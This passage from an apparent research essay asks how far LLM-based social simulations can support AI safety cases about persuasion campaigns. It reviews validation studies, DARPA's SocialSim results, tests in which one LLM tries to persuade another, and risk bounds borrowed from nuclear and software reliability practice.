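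Nuclear practice offers a partial remedy. The operator of a new plant runs commissioning tests to check the earlier analysis, then keeps collecting data throughout the plant's life. An AI developer could similarly release a model in stages and compare early observations with the simulation's predictions. However, these observations would come too late to inform the first release decision, and the comparison works only if the developer can detect persuasion campaigns and measure their effects. Withdrawing the model also wouldn't reverse changes in what people already believe.

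### Accidents that nobody can stage

Nuclear operators also have to analyse events they can't reproduce, since they can't melt down a working reactor to test a computer program's predictions. ONR acknowledges in its guide that the experimental data on severe accidents are "subject to considerable uncertainty" and that the necessary experiments are too large and exotic for most operators to carry out alone. Operators instead rely on programs that international groups have developed and continue to validate. ONR still expects operators of high-hazard plants to analyse severe accidents, and they may not leave one out merely because it is improbable.

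The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) accepts simulations as evidence about some of the worst accidents it considers, so a simulation can be evidence about an event that nobody can stage. This doesn't mean ONR would accept a spread estimate as the sole basis for releasing a model, because severe accident analysis serves a different purpose.

The main purpose of severe accident analysis is to find further ways to prevent or limit an accident and to prepare for an emergency. ONR describes the typical questions as "what more can reasonably be done?" and what would need to happen if the accident occurred. The analysis supplements design basis analysis, in which operators use conservative assumptions to show that the plant can withstand a wide range of more likely faults. Those protections remain in place if the severe accident model is wrong, whereas a release supported only by a spread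 estimate has no other safeguard to fall back on.

The separation isn't complete, however. Severe accident analysis also feeds into a probabilistic analysis of the plant, and inspectors compare the results with numerical targets. Under one target, the total risk of accidents that would eventually kill 100 or more people should be below one in 100,000 per year, and the objective is one in 10 million. Models of events that nobody can stage therefore affect the judgement that a plant is safe enough, which makes the developer's reply stronger than it first appears.

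Besides the models, operators need to know how often pumps, valves and people fail to make that calculation. The 2026 draft calls for data from the plant itself, or a justification for using general data or expert judgement instead. To show that an accident with a large release of radiation is extremely unlikely, operators need evidence of several layers of protection as well as a low calculated frequency. A spread estimate has no operating record like a plant's to support its sharing rate.

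Under ONR's rules, operators who can't carry out a realistic analysis with confidence because of the remaining uncertainty should use a conservative or bounding one, with pessimistic assumptions. If the uncertainty significantly affects the assessed risk, there should also be research to confirm the assumptions. The comparison with nuclear accidents thus supports using spread simulations to find dangerous campaigns, choose safeguards and plan a response, but developers would also have to measure what they have so far assumed.

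The sharing rate would be the obvious thing to measure first. A trial could let participants forward an AI's argument on a harmless topic to friends who had agreed to take part, and record how many forwarded it and whether the friends changed their minds. AI developers could pay for such trials jointly, as nuclear operators benefit from shared experiments that few could run alone.

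## How well have social simulations matched real populations?

Social simulations have matched real populations better on averages and overall volumes than on the variety of people's behaviour or sudden bursts of activity. This is a problem for estimates of spread, which depend heavily on that variety and those bursts. Most tests against real online activity have measured posts and shares rather than whether people changed their minds.

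Researchers have tested simulations at three levels. Some tests check single answers, such as a simulated person's reply to a survey question. Others check average treatment effects, meaning how much an intervention changes a group's average response. A third kind checks how far something spreads through a population, such as how many users reshare a post. Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at another. A simulation could predict every survey answer correctly and still get the spread of a post wrong if its simulated network links the wrong people.

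### How researchers check their simulations

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 papers in which LLMs play interacting people. They call validation subjective if it depends on someone's judgement, as when crowd-workers rate how believable the characters are or the researchers remark that the output resembles a familiar social pattern. Fifteen papers relied on subjective validation alone, and another seven used it as their only primary technique.

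Untrained people are poor at recognising AI-written material, so they can judge a simulation realistic even if it doesn't behave much like a population. Comparing the simulation with real data is better, but only if the comparison covers the behaviour being estimated. Larooij and Törnberg found that studies simulating social media often checked whether the posts read like real ones. An estimate of spread depends on who reacts to whom, and when, which a simulation can get wrong even if it imitates the style perfectly. Most of the papers they reviewed also relied on a single run, although LLM output varies between runs.

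*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 prominent papers from 2023 to 2025, of which 14 compared their results with some real-world benchmark. Wu and colleagues found that 20 of the 21 did at least some sensitivity analysis, which tests whether a result holds when the set-up changes. Larooij and Törnberg seem to disagree, writing that none of the papers they reviewed did what was necessary. But the two reviews used different samples and applied different standards. Wu and colleagues counted nine papers among the 20 that varied only one aspect of the simulation.

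### Single answers

Wu and colleagues recount the best-known early success, in which Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 the demographic profiles of thousands of real survey respondents and had it answer in their place. Its answers reproduced many relationships in the human data, such as those between people's backgrounds, attitudes and votes.

Bisbee and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT's answers with the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. Average opinions were close, but the simulated answers varied much less than the real ones. Statistical analyses of the two datasets often led to different, sometimes opposite, conclusions. The same prompt also produced different distributions of answers at different times.

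An LLM may therefore give a reasonable estimate of a population's average view at the start of a simulated campaign, which a developer can check against a poll. It is much less reliable for estimating how many people hold that view loosely enough for a message to change it.

These studies compare groups of answers. It is harder to check whether a simulated person behaves like a particular real person, because researchers need a record of what that person did in the same situation. Larooij and Törnberg suggest using linked surveys, experiments or records of online activity, all of which raise ethical questions. Nearly all the studies they reviewed instead used an off-the-shelf LLM and a written description of a person.

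### Average effects of an intervention

*OASIS* (2024), a simulator for up to a million LLM-played users, includes a test that resembles a trial. The researchers gave comments on a simulated version of Reddit an initial like or dislike and observed whether other users followed that rating. People tend to follow the initial rating, and the simulated users did too, but Larooij and Törnberg report a stronger effect in the simulation than among humans.

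The simulation therefore predicted the direction of the effect correctly but not its size. In a persuasion study, an error like this would make a campaign that buys fake likes look more effective than it is. It would also exaggerate the benefit of a safeguard against fake likes, so comparing simulation runs with and without the safeguard would not remove the error.

Tests based on economic games give contradictory results even about average behaviour. Wu and colleagues describe one study in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated far more than people do, and another in which LLMs never cooperated again with a partner who had defected once. In a third, most LLMs used up a shared resource. The studies used different games, prompts and models, which may explain some of the disagreement. The team that found Llama 2 so cooperative also found Llama 3 much more exploitative. A validation result for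 one LLM is therefore weak evidence about its successor, and developers replace their models often.

### How much the results depend on small choices

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* measured how much such results depend on details of the set-up. In its first case study, two LLMs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The researchers ran each version 30 times.

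In this game, switching between a paragraph and a bulleted list shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 76 percentage points, though both formats described the players as strategic and eager for the highest payoff. The same change shifted the rate by about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. Describing the same payoffs in moral terms also raised cooperation, but changing how the program displayed earlier rounds usually changed the rate by less than 10 points.

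The second case study is closer to a spread estimate. A hundred LLM-simulated users, each with a fixed view on AI regulation, posted, reposted and replied over 15 rounds. The researchers measured the share of interactions between users on the same side, giving more weight to pairs who interacted often.

| Change to the simulation | Interactions within the same side |
|---|---|
| Starting network with the fewest like-minded connections | 46% |
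| Starting networks with slightly more of them | 54% in both |
| Feed of 5 posts | 54% |
| Feed of 10 posts | 57% |

A small change in who followed whom turned a mostly mixed conversation into a mostly one-sided one. The paper doesn't count this as a defect, because real networks differ in the same way. A researcher who claims that echo chambers form should therefore say which networks they form in. But we learn nothing about society from a difference caused by bullet points.

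The users' views never changed in the second study, so it doesn't show how sensitive simulated persuasion is. A stable result can also be inaccurate. DeepSeek's players cooperated at almost the same rate in both formats, but that rate could still be far from the human rate.

### The average persona

Wu and colleagues argue that LLMs tend to act as an "average persona", reproducing typical human behaviour but leaving out much of the variation around it. One of their examples is a game in which players choose a number and try to get closest to two-thirds of the group's average. GPT-4 favoured the same numbers as people (33, 50 and 66) but chose other numbers much less often than people did.

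In Wu and colleagues' review, all 14 papers that had a real-world benchmark compared simulated averages with it. Wu and colleagues classified seven as matching, five as partly matching and two as not matching. Only nine of the 14 looked at variation, and seven of those found less of it than among humans. Neither of the other two showed that its simulated people varied as much as real ones. Wu and colleagues chose papers from leading conferences and highly cited work, so these counts don't describe the whole field, but there is no obvious reason why less prominent papers would do better.

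The similarity among simulated people probably comes from training LLMs to predict text, which rewards common expressions and discourages rare ones. Giving each simulated person a different biography doesn't necessarily help. In one simulated evacuation, the biographies produced some differences between groups, but individuals still followed surprisingly similar paths.

### Why a few unusual people can decide how far something spreads

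Wu and colleagues cite the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold models, in which people join in once enough others have done so. Suppose that 100 people can see how many others have shared a post. One will share it unprompted, another once one person has, another once two have, and so on, up to a person who will share it only once the other 99 have. The first person shares, which prompts the second, and eventually all 100 share.

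Now suppose the person who was waiting for one other person to share waits for two instead. The first person shares and nobody follows. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the number of sharers drops from 100 to 1. If everyone had the average threshold, nobody would share. A simulation that reproduced the average perfectly could give any of these results.

The same problem affects the chain calculation, in which a message convinces 10% of the people it reaches and R is the average number of new sharers each sharer creates. In all three populations below, people have an average of 50 contacts and an average 18% chance of passing on a message that convinces them. The table assumes that the message has the same chance of reaching and convincing each person.

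| Population | R |
|---|---|
| Everyone has 50 contacts and an 18% chance of sharing | 0.90 |
| 10% have 230 contacts and a 90% chance; 90% have 30 contacts and a 10% chance | 2.34 |
| 10% have 230 contacts and never share; 90% have 30 contacts and a 20% chance | 0.54 |

A campaign dies out in the first and third populations and keeps growing in the second. The outcome depends on whether the best-connected people are also the most eager to share. A population of average personas could therefore make a campaign look either weaker or stronger than it would really be, and a developer can't correct for this by adding a fixed safety margin.

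In the Italian vaccine data, five Twitter users at first accounted for most reshares of low-quality content, which suggests that the issue is serious. A modeller can copy an uneven network from a platform, but if an LLM decides who shares, the model also has to reproduce the habits of people like those five.

Wu and colleagues accept that a simulation with too little variety can still show qualitative patterns in a group, provided its averages match the human ones. They urge caution about exact proportions and frequencies. That caution applies to a claim that a campaign changes fewer than 1,000 additional minds, because the claim is quantitative.

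### DARPA's tests against real online activity

The most demanding tests of simulations of how information spreads online came from SocialSim, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to DARPA's *Computational Simulation of Online Social Behavior*, the US government relied on small teams of experts to speculate about this spread, and nobody knew how accurate they were. SocialSim had research teams simulate activity on real platforms and scored the results against what users did. The simulations predate today's LLMs and mostly used statistics and rules.

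*Massive Multi-Agent Data-Driven Simulations of the GitHub Ecosystem* (Blythe, Bollenbacher and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the winning entries in an early challenge to simulate all public activity in February 2018 on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. The simulation had about 3 million agents, which took 30 million actions on 6 million projects.

The team compared six models, and none was best on every measure. The most successful overall was a simple one in which each agent kept acting at its own past rate and chose actions and projects as often as it had before. For comparison, the team copied the previous two weeks of real activity and changed the dates. This copy predicted which projects would be most popular better than the simulated agents did, but was much worse at predicting how many problems users would report on each one.

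Predictions based on past habits worked well partly because GitHub users change their behaviour slowly. An influence campaign is meant to change behaviour, so a method that assumes people will carry on as before is poorly suited to predicting its effects. Even on GitHub, about 30% of the 500 most popular projects changed every month, and one month of training data generally worked better than a longer history.

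Blythe and colleagues also found that simulating a sample of tens or hundreds of thousands of users gave inconsistent and often misleading results, so they simulated everyone. LLM-simulated populations are usually much smaller, such as the 10,000 civilians in the main experiments by Olejnik and colleagues. A network designed for 10,000 people may avoid some of the problems of a sample taken from a larger network, but a developer would need to check that the result holds as the population grows.

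A later challenge directly tested simulations of how information spreads. In *Massive Cross-Platform Simulations of Online Social Networks*, Murić, Tregubov and colleagues (2020) simulated six weeks of activity by hundreds of thousands of users on GitHub, Reddit and Twitter. They tracked how web links, names of malicious software and identifiers for security flaws moved between platforms. The measures included how many times users shared each item, how many users shared it, and how fast and for how long it spread.

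Their approach outperformed the other entries across a broad range of measures. The best version started with a simple simulation based on past frequencies, then added models trained to predict which posts a user was likely to respond to and bursts of activity copied from earlier data. It came first on almost every measure of spread across platforms for the population as a whole. A random replay of old events scored zero on all the measures for separate communities. This is good evidence that a simulation can capture something real about spread.

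Adding copied bursts improved predictions of when shares happened, but not of the bursts' properties, such as their number and size. Murić and colleagues concluded that bursts are hard to predict without signals from outside the platform. Their model of individual retweets was 92% accurate on test data, so predicting single actions well was not enough to predict bursts across the group.

*Social-Media Activity Forecasting with Exogenous Information Signals* (2021), by another SocialSim team, reached a similar conclusion. It forecast daily activity on Twitter and YouTube around a political crisis and an international economic project. Past activity was essential for predicting the usual volume but not enough to predict the peaks, so the team added data on news, armed conflicts and related Reddit discussions.

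Unlike these teams, a developer who simulates a campaign decides when it starts and doesn't have to predict that. The developer must still predict how large a reaction the campaign provokes, and the burst results are little reason to think simulations can do this well. SocialSim also measured what people posted and shared, not what they believed.

### LLM-simulated populations and real cascades

Researchers have since tested LLM-simulated populations on the same kind of problem. *OASIS* compared simulated and real spread for 198 Twitter posts, each of which had spread among 100 to 700 users. It compared three measures over time for each post: the number of users who took part, the length of the longest chain of shares, and the largest number of users at any one step along the chains.

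These are the right quantities for estimating spread, but in their review, Wu and colleagues rate the paper's overall agreement with human averages as mixed and its variation as lower than in human data. A developer who relied on a simulation like MOSAIC, in which misinformation spread too slowly, would underestimate a campaign's spread.

Another weakness of tests on old posts, which SocialSim largely avoided, is that the LLM may already know what happened. The 198 posts come from collections published in 2015 and 2016, so the LLM's training data may include the stories and accounts of what followed. Wu and colleagues warn that LLMs can recognise a past event even after researchers remove identifying details from the prompt. A good match may then show only that the LLM remembers the outcome, which wouldn't help it simulate a future campaign.

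Some newer studies compare more aspects of a discussion. *POSIM* (2026) uses nine measures, three each for user behaviour, post content, and network structure and spread. Separate scores are useful because a simulation can imitate the tone of a debate and still get the spread wrong. For a persuasion safety case, the scores for behaviour and structure matter most.

*DynamiX* (2025) compares simulated attitudes with real public attitudes during several events. Its simulations came closer to the real average and range of attitudes than the agent-based models and other LLM-based simulators in the comparison. The researchers found that LLM-driven simulators tend to make attitudes converge too quickly around a few core users, which produces relatively extreme swings. An LLM-simulated population can therefore be too uniform and still exaggerate the influence of prominent users.

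Harder tests include events in which opinion reversed. *Coupling Macro Dynamics and Micro States for Long-Horizon Social Simulation* (2026) collected such reversals from the Chinese platforms Weibo and Douyin, scored several methods on them, and reported improvements over using an LLM directly. A campaign that loses support once people expose it would be a similar case. But a safety case also needs an estimate of the remaining error, because a method can outperform another simulator and still not be accurate enough.

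A simulator's inputs also matter. *Rethinking Social Simulation in Open-Population Systems* (2026) separates what a method predicts from what researchers supply to it. SEISMIC, for instance, forecasts a post's final popularity from its early reshares. That could help a platform judge a campaign already under way, but a developer assessing a new model before release has no reshares from campaigns that use it.

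### Do tests of one LLM persuading another predict effects on people?

Some developers and researchers measure persuasion by having one LLM try to change another's mind. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models this way at Shanghai AI Laboratory. In one experiment, each model tried to reverse the attitude of an LLM playing a voter. In the other, it tried to manipulate how LLMs voted. The table shows four of the ten models.

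| Persuading model | Average shift in attitude | Attempts that shifted attitude the intended way | Successful vote manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.21 | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.87 | 98.8% | 77.4% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 3.64 | 82.2% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.69 | 82.6% | 65.3% |

The two experiments do not agree well on which models are most persuasive. Doubao had the lowest success rate of all ten models on attitudes and the highest on votes. The rank correlation, which is 1 for lists in the same order and 0 for unrelated orders, is only about 0.1 between the two success rates and about 0.5 between the average shift and the voting result. If two tests with LLMs agree this poorly, there is little reason to assume that either predicts how people would respond.

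Liu and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment with human participants on nine controversial topics, but they do not check whether a model's score against LLMs predicts its score against people. The reported findings suggest that people and LLMs respond differently. More capable models were clearly more persuasive with humans, but capability was less closely linked to success in the voting experiment. Weaker persuaders often hardened people's original views, while LLM targets rarely moved away from the position being argued.

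The score also depends on which model plays the target. Liu and colleagues attribute the high success rates to LLMs' tendency to comply, which comes partly from being trained to please users. They retrained two target models on 9,566 records of human behaviour, to which an LLM had added reasoning about how people resist persuasion. With the same persuaders, the average shift then fell from 3.56 to 1.34 for the smaller target and from 3.29 to 1.68 for the larger one.

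This shows how much a spread estimate could depend on which LLM simulates the public. If the share of people convinced in the chain calculation fell in proportion to the smaller target's shift, R would drop from 0.9 to 0.34, and the expected chain would shrink from 10 sharers to 1.5. The experiment doesn't show whether the original or the retrained target is closer to real people. Greater resistance to persuasion is an improvement in an AI assistant, but it could make a simulated voter harder to persuade than a real one, and the simulation would then underestimate the risk.

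Tests in which one LLM tries to persuade another are cheap and fast, and a sudden jump in a model's score would be a good reason to run a trial with people. Using these tests to set persuasion rates for a simulated population requires a comparison in which the same models try to persuade both LLMs and humans on the same topics.

### The case for optimism

Anthis and colleagues (2025) argue that LLM social simulations are a promising research method and that their problems are tractable. In Wu and colleagues' summary of this argument, simulations could overcome practical barriers to collecting data from people if researchers manage problems such as bias and a lack of diversity.

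Several results suggest that social simulations can be improved. Nearly all the studies in Larooij and Törnberg's review used LLMs without adapting them to the task, so their failures don't show what an adapted model could do. Retraining by Liu and colleagues changed how easily a simulated person gives in, so developers don't have to accept a simulated public that is too agreeable. Researchers can also use data from real people to correct simulated results statistically. In SocialSim, learning from users' past behaviour measurably improved simulations of how information spreads.

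Some questions may not need much variety among the simulated people. Wu and colleagues mention an LLM version of Schelling's housing model in which segregated neighbourhoods emerged even though the simulated residents were fairly alike. Variety may also matter little when a developer wants to know whether a certain kind of campaign can spread at all, or which kinds deserve a closer look.

All of these improvements require human data to fit or check the simulations. Survey data are plentiful, and platforms hold data on reshares, but researchers have not yet collected data on how beliefs pass from person to person.

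## How much confidence can a simulated estimate give a safety argument?

A simulated estimate of spread can give a safety argument only as much confidence as the developer has in the simulation behind it. More runs reduce the random error in the result, but not the chance that the simulation models people incorrectly. When a developer claims that a risk is very low, the chance that the simulation is wrong usually matters more than the probability it calculates.

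### Variation between runs and errors in the model

In the hypothetical safety case, the developer claims that the new model would help a campaign change fewer than 1,000 additional minds. If a detailed simulation of that campaign exceeds this limit in one run out of 1,000, the estimated probability of exceeding it is 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.003% to 0.56%. If the developer does a million runs and 1,000 of them exceed the limit, the interval shrinks to between 0.094% and 0.106%.

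That narrow interval describes the simulation, not the world, because every run used the same unmeasured sharing rate.

Varying the inputs between runs is more informative than repeating one set. If the developer considers every sharing rate from 10% to 30% equally likely, about 11% of those rates push the average increase past 1,000, compared with the 0.1% from repeating one set of inputs. But this method covers only the inputs the modeller thought to vary. If campaigns start recruiting celebrities and the program has no rule for celebrities, varying the sharing rate will not reveal the problem.

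### Adding the chance that the model is wrong

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) worked out how to include the chance of a flawed argument in a risk estimate. Their test case was the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, which physicists had answered by calculating extremely low probabilities. Ord and colleagues point out that such a calculation gives the probability of catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound.

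For a simulation, the equivalent condition is that the model is adequate for the question. Harm can happen in two ways: either the model is adequate and harm occurs anyway, or the model is inadequate and harm occurs. Since exactly one of these must be true whenever harm occurs, their probabilities add up:

P(harm) = P(harm and adequate) + P(harm and inadequate)

The probability of two things together is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. This gives the full formula:

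P(harm) = P(harm | adequate) × P(adequate) + P(harm | inadequate) × P(inadequate)

The vertical bar means "given that". A simulation supplies only P(harm | adequate), and the developer has to get the other values elsewhere.

Take some illustrative numbers, which come from no real system. The simulation gives a 0.001 chance of harm, the developer is 80% sure that the simulation is adequate, and harm has a 0.05 chance if it isn't:

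P(harm) = 0.001 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0008 + 0.01 = 0.0108

The result is almost eleven times the simulated probability, and 93% of it comes from the chance that the simulation is wrong. The table shows how different improvements change the total.

| Change | P(harm) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0108 |
| Simulated probability falls from 0.001 to 0 | 0.0100 |
| Chance of inadequacy falls from 0.2 to 0.1 | 0.0059 |
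| Chance of harm if inadequate falls from 0.05 to 0.01 | 0.0028 |

More runs can change only the simulated probability, so they can never take the total below 0.01. Validation can reduce the chance that the simulation is inadequate. To reduce the chance of harm if it is inadequate, the developer needs protection that doesn't depend on the simulation's predictions, such as monitoring that catches campaigns early.

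The formula also limits how far a simulation can lower the risk estimate. Suppose the developer would have put the risk at 5% without any simulation and returns to that figure if the simulation turns out to be inadequate. The simulation has then cut the estimate from 5% to about 1.1%, which is useful. But even a simulation that never produced harm could cut it only to 1%, because there is a one-in-five chance that the simulation is inadequate and the estimate returns to 5%. The chance of inadequacy would have to be below two in a million to meet a limit as strict as the one in ten million per year that Buhl and colleagues used in their sketch.

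### Where the chance of inadequacy comes from

Nobody has measured how often social simulations are adequate for a release decision, so the 80% is a guess. To make such a guess easier to examine, Ord and colleagues suggest splitting it into the chances that the background theory is adequate, that the model is adequate given the theory, and that the calculations are correct.

For a spread estimate, the theory might be that beliefs pass from person to person through contact. The model would include the network, the rates and the choice of LLM, and the calculations would be the code. If a developer has 95% confidence in the theory, 85% in the model and 99% in the code, the product is about 80%. Perfect code would raise it only to 81%, so spending most of the budget on checking the code would address the smallest of the three sources of doubt.

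Even so, calculation errors are common enough to matter when someone claims a very low risk. Ord and colleagues cite studies in which hospital staff got 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, and an analysis of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in roughly 11% of statistical results. They also cite an estimate that journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. None of these figures is about social simulation. In that field's validation record, only half of the benchmarked papers that Wu and colleagues reviewed matched human averages. At 50% adequacy, the total in the example would be 0.0255.

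Extra uncertainty can in general lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. But if a simulation puts the chance of harm at 0.001, that figure can be too high by at most 0.001 and too low by far more, so almost any other plausible value would raise the overall estimate.

### The conservative bound from software safety

The 0.05 in the example is the hardest number to defend because it describes what happens when the developer's best model has failed. Software engineers have a way to avoid needing such a number. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes a theory of certification that uses confidence that a program has no faults to make a conservative prediction of how it will perform.

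The same reasoning works for any upper limit on a failure probability. Suppose an assessor is 1 − x confident that the probability of failure is at most y. In the worst case consistent with that belief, the probability is exactly y if the assessor is right, and failure is certain if the assessor is wrong. The expected probability of failure is then at most

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

With x = 0.1 and y = 0.001, the bound is 0.1 + 0.001 − 0.0001 = 0.1009. Without further information, an assessor who is 90% confident that the chance of failure is at most one in 1,000 can therefore conclude only that the expected chance is at most about one in ten. To bring the bound below one in 1,000, both x and y have to be below 0.001.

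This separates the claimed risk, y, from the doubt about the claim, x. A phrase like "very low risk" doesn't distinguish between them. A developer can easily make the claim more impressive by lowering y, but if x stays at 0.1, lowering y from one in 1,000 to one in a million reduces the bound only from 0.1009 to about 0.1000.

A conservative result can only be as pessimistic as the assessor's beliefs and observations allow, so a very pessimistic one shows which unfavourable possibilities the evidence has failed to exclude. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) makes this point about a related family of methods, in response to the complaint that they are too pessimistic. The same reasoning answers the objection that the bound here is too pessimistic because the campaign might still change only 300 minds if a spread simulation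 turned out to be wrong.

That seems the right reply, as long as nobody mistakes the bound for a best estimate. A developer can lower the bound from 0.1009 by supporting one more claim. If there is good evidence that the chance of harm would be at most 0.05 even if the simulation is wrong, the bound falls to 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059. The question is then whether that evidence is good, which is more useful to argue about than how pessimistic to be.

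### How many correct predictions would be enough?

A developer could also base the chance of inadequacy on a track record. Engineers often test safety-critical software by requiring it to handle a fixed number of random demands without failure. By the standard calculation, 29 successes in a row give 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 10%, because a system that failed more often would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 29 (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047). Showing a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 successes in a row.

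For a spread simulation, a demand would be a campaign, and a success would be a correct prediction of whether the campaign passes the limit. If the simulation predicted all 29 campaigns correctly, the developer could put x = 0.05 and y = 0.1 into the conservative bound and conclude that the chance of a wrong answer is at most about 15%, slightly better than the 20% in the worked example. Researchers would need to measure changed minds in all 29 campaigns, and no such dataset exists.

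*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that the calculation also requires testers to generate each test case with the same probability as it would have in real operation. The campaigns researchers have studied are unlikely to meet this condition, since investigators mostly find the clumsy ones. The tests must also be independent, but ten campaigns on one platform during one election probably succeed or fail for some of the same reasons.

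*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments* reports a result by Littlewood and Wright (1997) that, after a failure has been fixed, it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to start counting again from zero. A modeller whose simulation makes a wrong prediction will naturally fix it and restart the count of correct predictions. Modellers who adjust a simulation until it reproduces every past campaign, and then report a perfect score, likewise drop the failures from the record and assume that every fix worked.

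### Calibrating simulated people against real ones

Developers can get firmer guarantees for some of the simulation's inputs. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to justify using LLMs in place of people in behavioural research.

Most checks on social simulations use what researchers call heuristic validation. Researchers show that an LLM's answers resemble human answers in one setting, then trust the LLM in a related setting where they have no human data. The answers may be similar in the direction or size of an effect, or similar enough that readers can't tell them apart.

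Hullman and colleagues argue that such resemblance, however close, doesn't guarantee a correct result, because small errors can correlate with the thing under study. Suppose the old model convinces 5% of people and the new one 6%, and an LLM predicts 5.5% for both. Each prediction is off by only half a percentage point, and the errors average out to zero. But the predictions miss the difference between the models, which is what the safety case needs.

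In a simulation by Egami and colleagues (2024), an LLM labelled data with 90% accuracy. When the researchers used those labels in a regression, the estimate was off by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. False positives are also common. In a study that had LLMs repeat 156 published experiments, the LLMs reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

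The alternative is statistical calibration, in which researchers collect answers from some real people, have the LLM predict those same people's answers, and use the difference to correct a larger set of simulated answers. One version, prediction-powered inference, estimates an average like this:

estimate = human average − λ × (LLM average for the real participants − LLM average for the simulated ones)

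Suppose an AI convinces 6% of the participants in a trial. The LLM predicts 9% for those participants and 8% for a much larger simulated sample from the same population. Both predictions are far too high, but the shared error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference is weak evidence that the participants happened to be slightly easier to convince than the population as a whole. With λ at 0.5, the estimate becomes 6 − 0.5 × (9 − 8) = 5.5%. Researchers choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, and if the LLM's predictions are worthless, they can set it to zero and keep the human average.

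#### What calibration guarantees

With large enough samples, the calibrated estimate approaches the true human value, and its confidence intervals contain that value about as often as they should, even if the LLM is biased. This assumes that the real and simulated participants come from the same population, or that researchers can reweight them to match, and that the LLM was not trained on the data in question. Hullman and colleagues add that no method can guarantee an unbiased estimate from a single finite sample.

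Adding LLM predictions to human data has so far produced modest gains in precision. In one study, researchers added 100,000 LLM predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas, and the result was about as precise as 11,275 human decisions alone. In a survey application with 100 human responses, the gain was up to 14%. If a developer needs a large human sample to correct the LLM anyway, the simulated answers may not be worth the added complexity.

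#### Why the guarantee stops short of a whole society

Calibration is suitable when a developer wants to know how many people an AI convinces in conversation, or how many of them forward its argument, because researchers can observe a sample of people and compare what they do with the LLM's predictions.

For the campaign claim, a single observation would be an entire campaign in a society, and the developer has none before release. The formula starts with a human average, so without observations there is nothing to average and no error to correct.

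A large population doesn't solve this. The method treats participants as independent, but when a message spreads, one person's behaviour depends on who shared it with them, so a campaign that reaches a million people is closer to one observation than to a million. Past campaigns could supply a few more observations, but they used older AI systems and platforms, so they don't come from the same population as the campaign the developer wants to predict.

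A developer can still calibrate each input before running the simulation, which is well worth doing because it replaces guesses with measurements. But the guarantee from calibration covers only the inputs, so the rules that combine them, such as who hears from whom and how opponents react, remain as uncertain as before.

### When two simulations agree

There is always some chance that an argument contains a flaw, and under the formula from Ord and colleagues, that chance can keep a risk estimate based on a single argument from being very low. They address this by adding a second argument. If it is independent of the first, the chance that both are flawed is smaller than the chance that either one alone is.

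Suppose a developer builds two simulations, each with a 20% chance of being inadequate. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are inadequate is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Their agreement would mislead the developer only in that case, so a second simulation looks well worth building.

Now suppose that both simulations run on similar LLMs, and that there is a 10% chance that these LLMs share a fault, such as being harder to persuade than people are. Each simulation also has faults of its own, which bring its total chance of being inadequate to 20%. The chance that both are inadequate is then about 11%, nearly three times the figure for independent errors. If all their faults were shared, the chance would be 20%, and the second simulation would add nothing.

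*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) examines the same problem in systems built from several AI components. In its example, a system works if at least two of its three components do. The system would fail 33.8% of the time if the components failed independently, but about 37% of the time with the association that the researchers measured between them. The paper presents the 37% only as an illustration, because the association between pairs doesn't fully determine the failure rate. According to the paper, assuming nothing about dependence gives a bound too weak to be useful, while fitting the wrong model can give a false guarantee that more data won't fix.

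Two simulations of spread that differ only in their prompts or random numbers will probably still share errors. Using another company's LLM in one of them is better, though developers train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways. A rule-based model fitted to platform data would have less in common with either LLM simulation. The developer can also check for shared errors by running both simulations on the same past campaigns and counting how often both are wrong about the same one.

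A different kind of evidence helps a safety argument most. If testers run mock campaigns and the developer's monitoring catches nearly all of them, that result doesn't depend on whether an LLM shares posts the way people do. The mock campaigns may also be unrealistic, but probably for different reasons.

### Putting a number on a whole safety case

A spread estimate would be only one part of a safety case, and doubts about the other parts add up. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to quantify the total doubt, using part of a published argument about cyber misuse. The conclusion of that part follows only if all seven of its components hold.

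Barrett and colleagues found that to be 95% confident in a conclusion that depends on seven components, they needed 99.3% confidence in each one. They got this figure both by multiplying the confidences (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95) and by adding up the doubts (7 × 0.7% = 4.9%). They expect such high confidence to be very hard to reach, especially for claims about the future, and a full safety case has many more than seven components.

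Multiplying the confidence in each component assumes that the components are independent. Unlike with two simulations, shared errors here make the product too pessimistic. The argument fails if any component fails, so it fails less often when faults occur together than when they occur separately. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from one gives a lower limit on confidence that holds however the components depend on each other.

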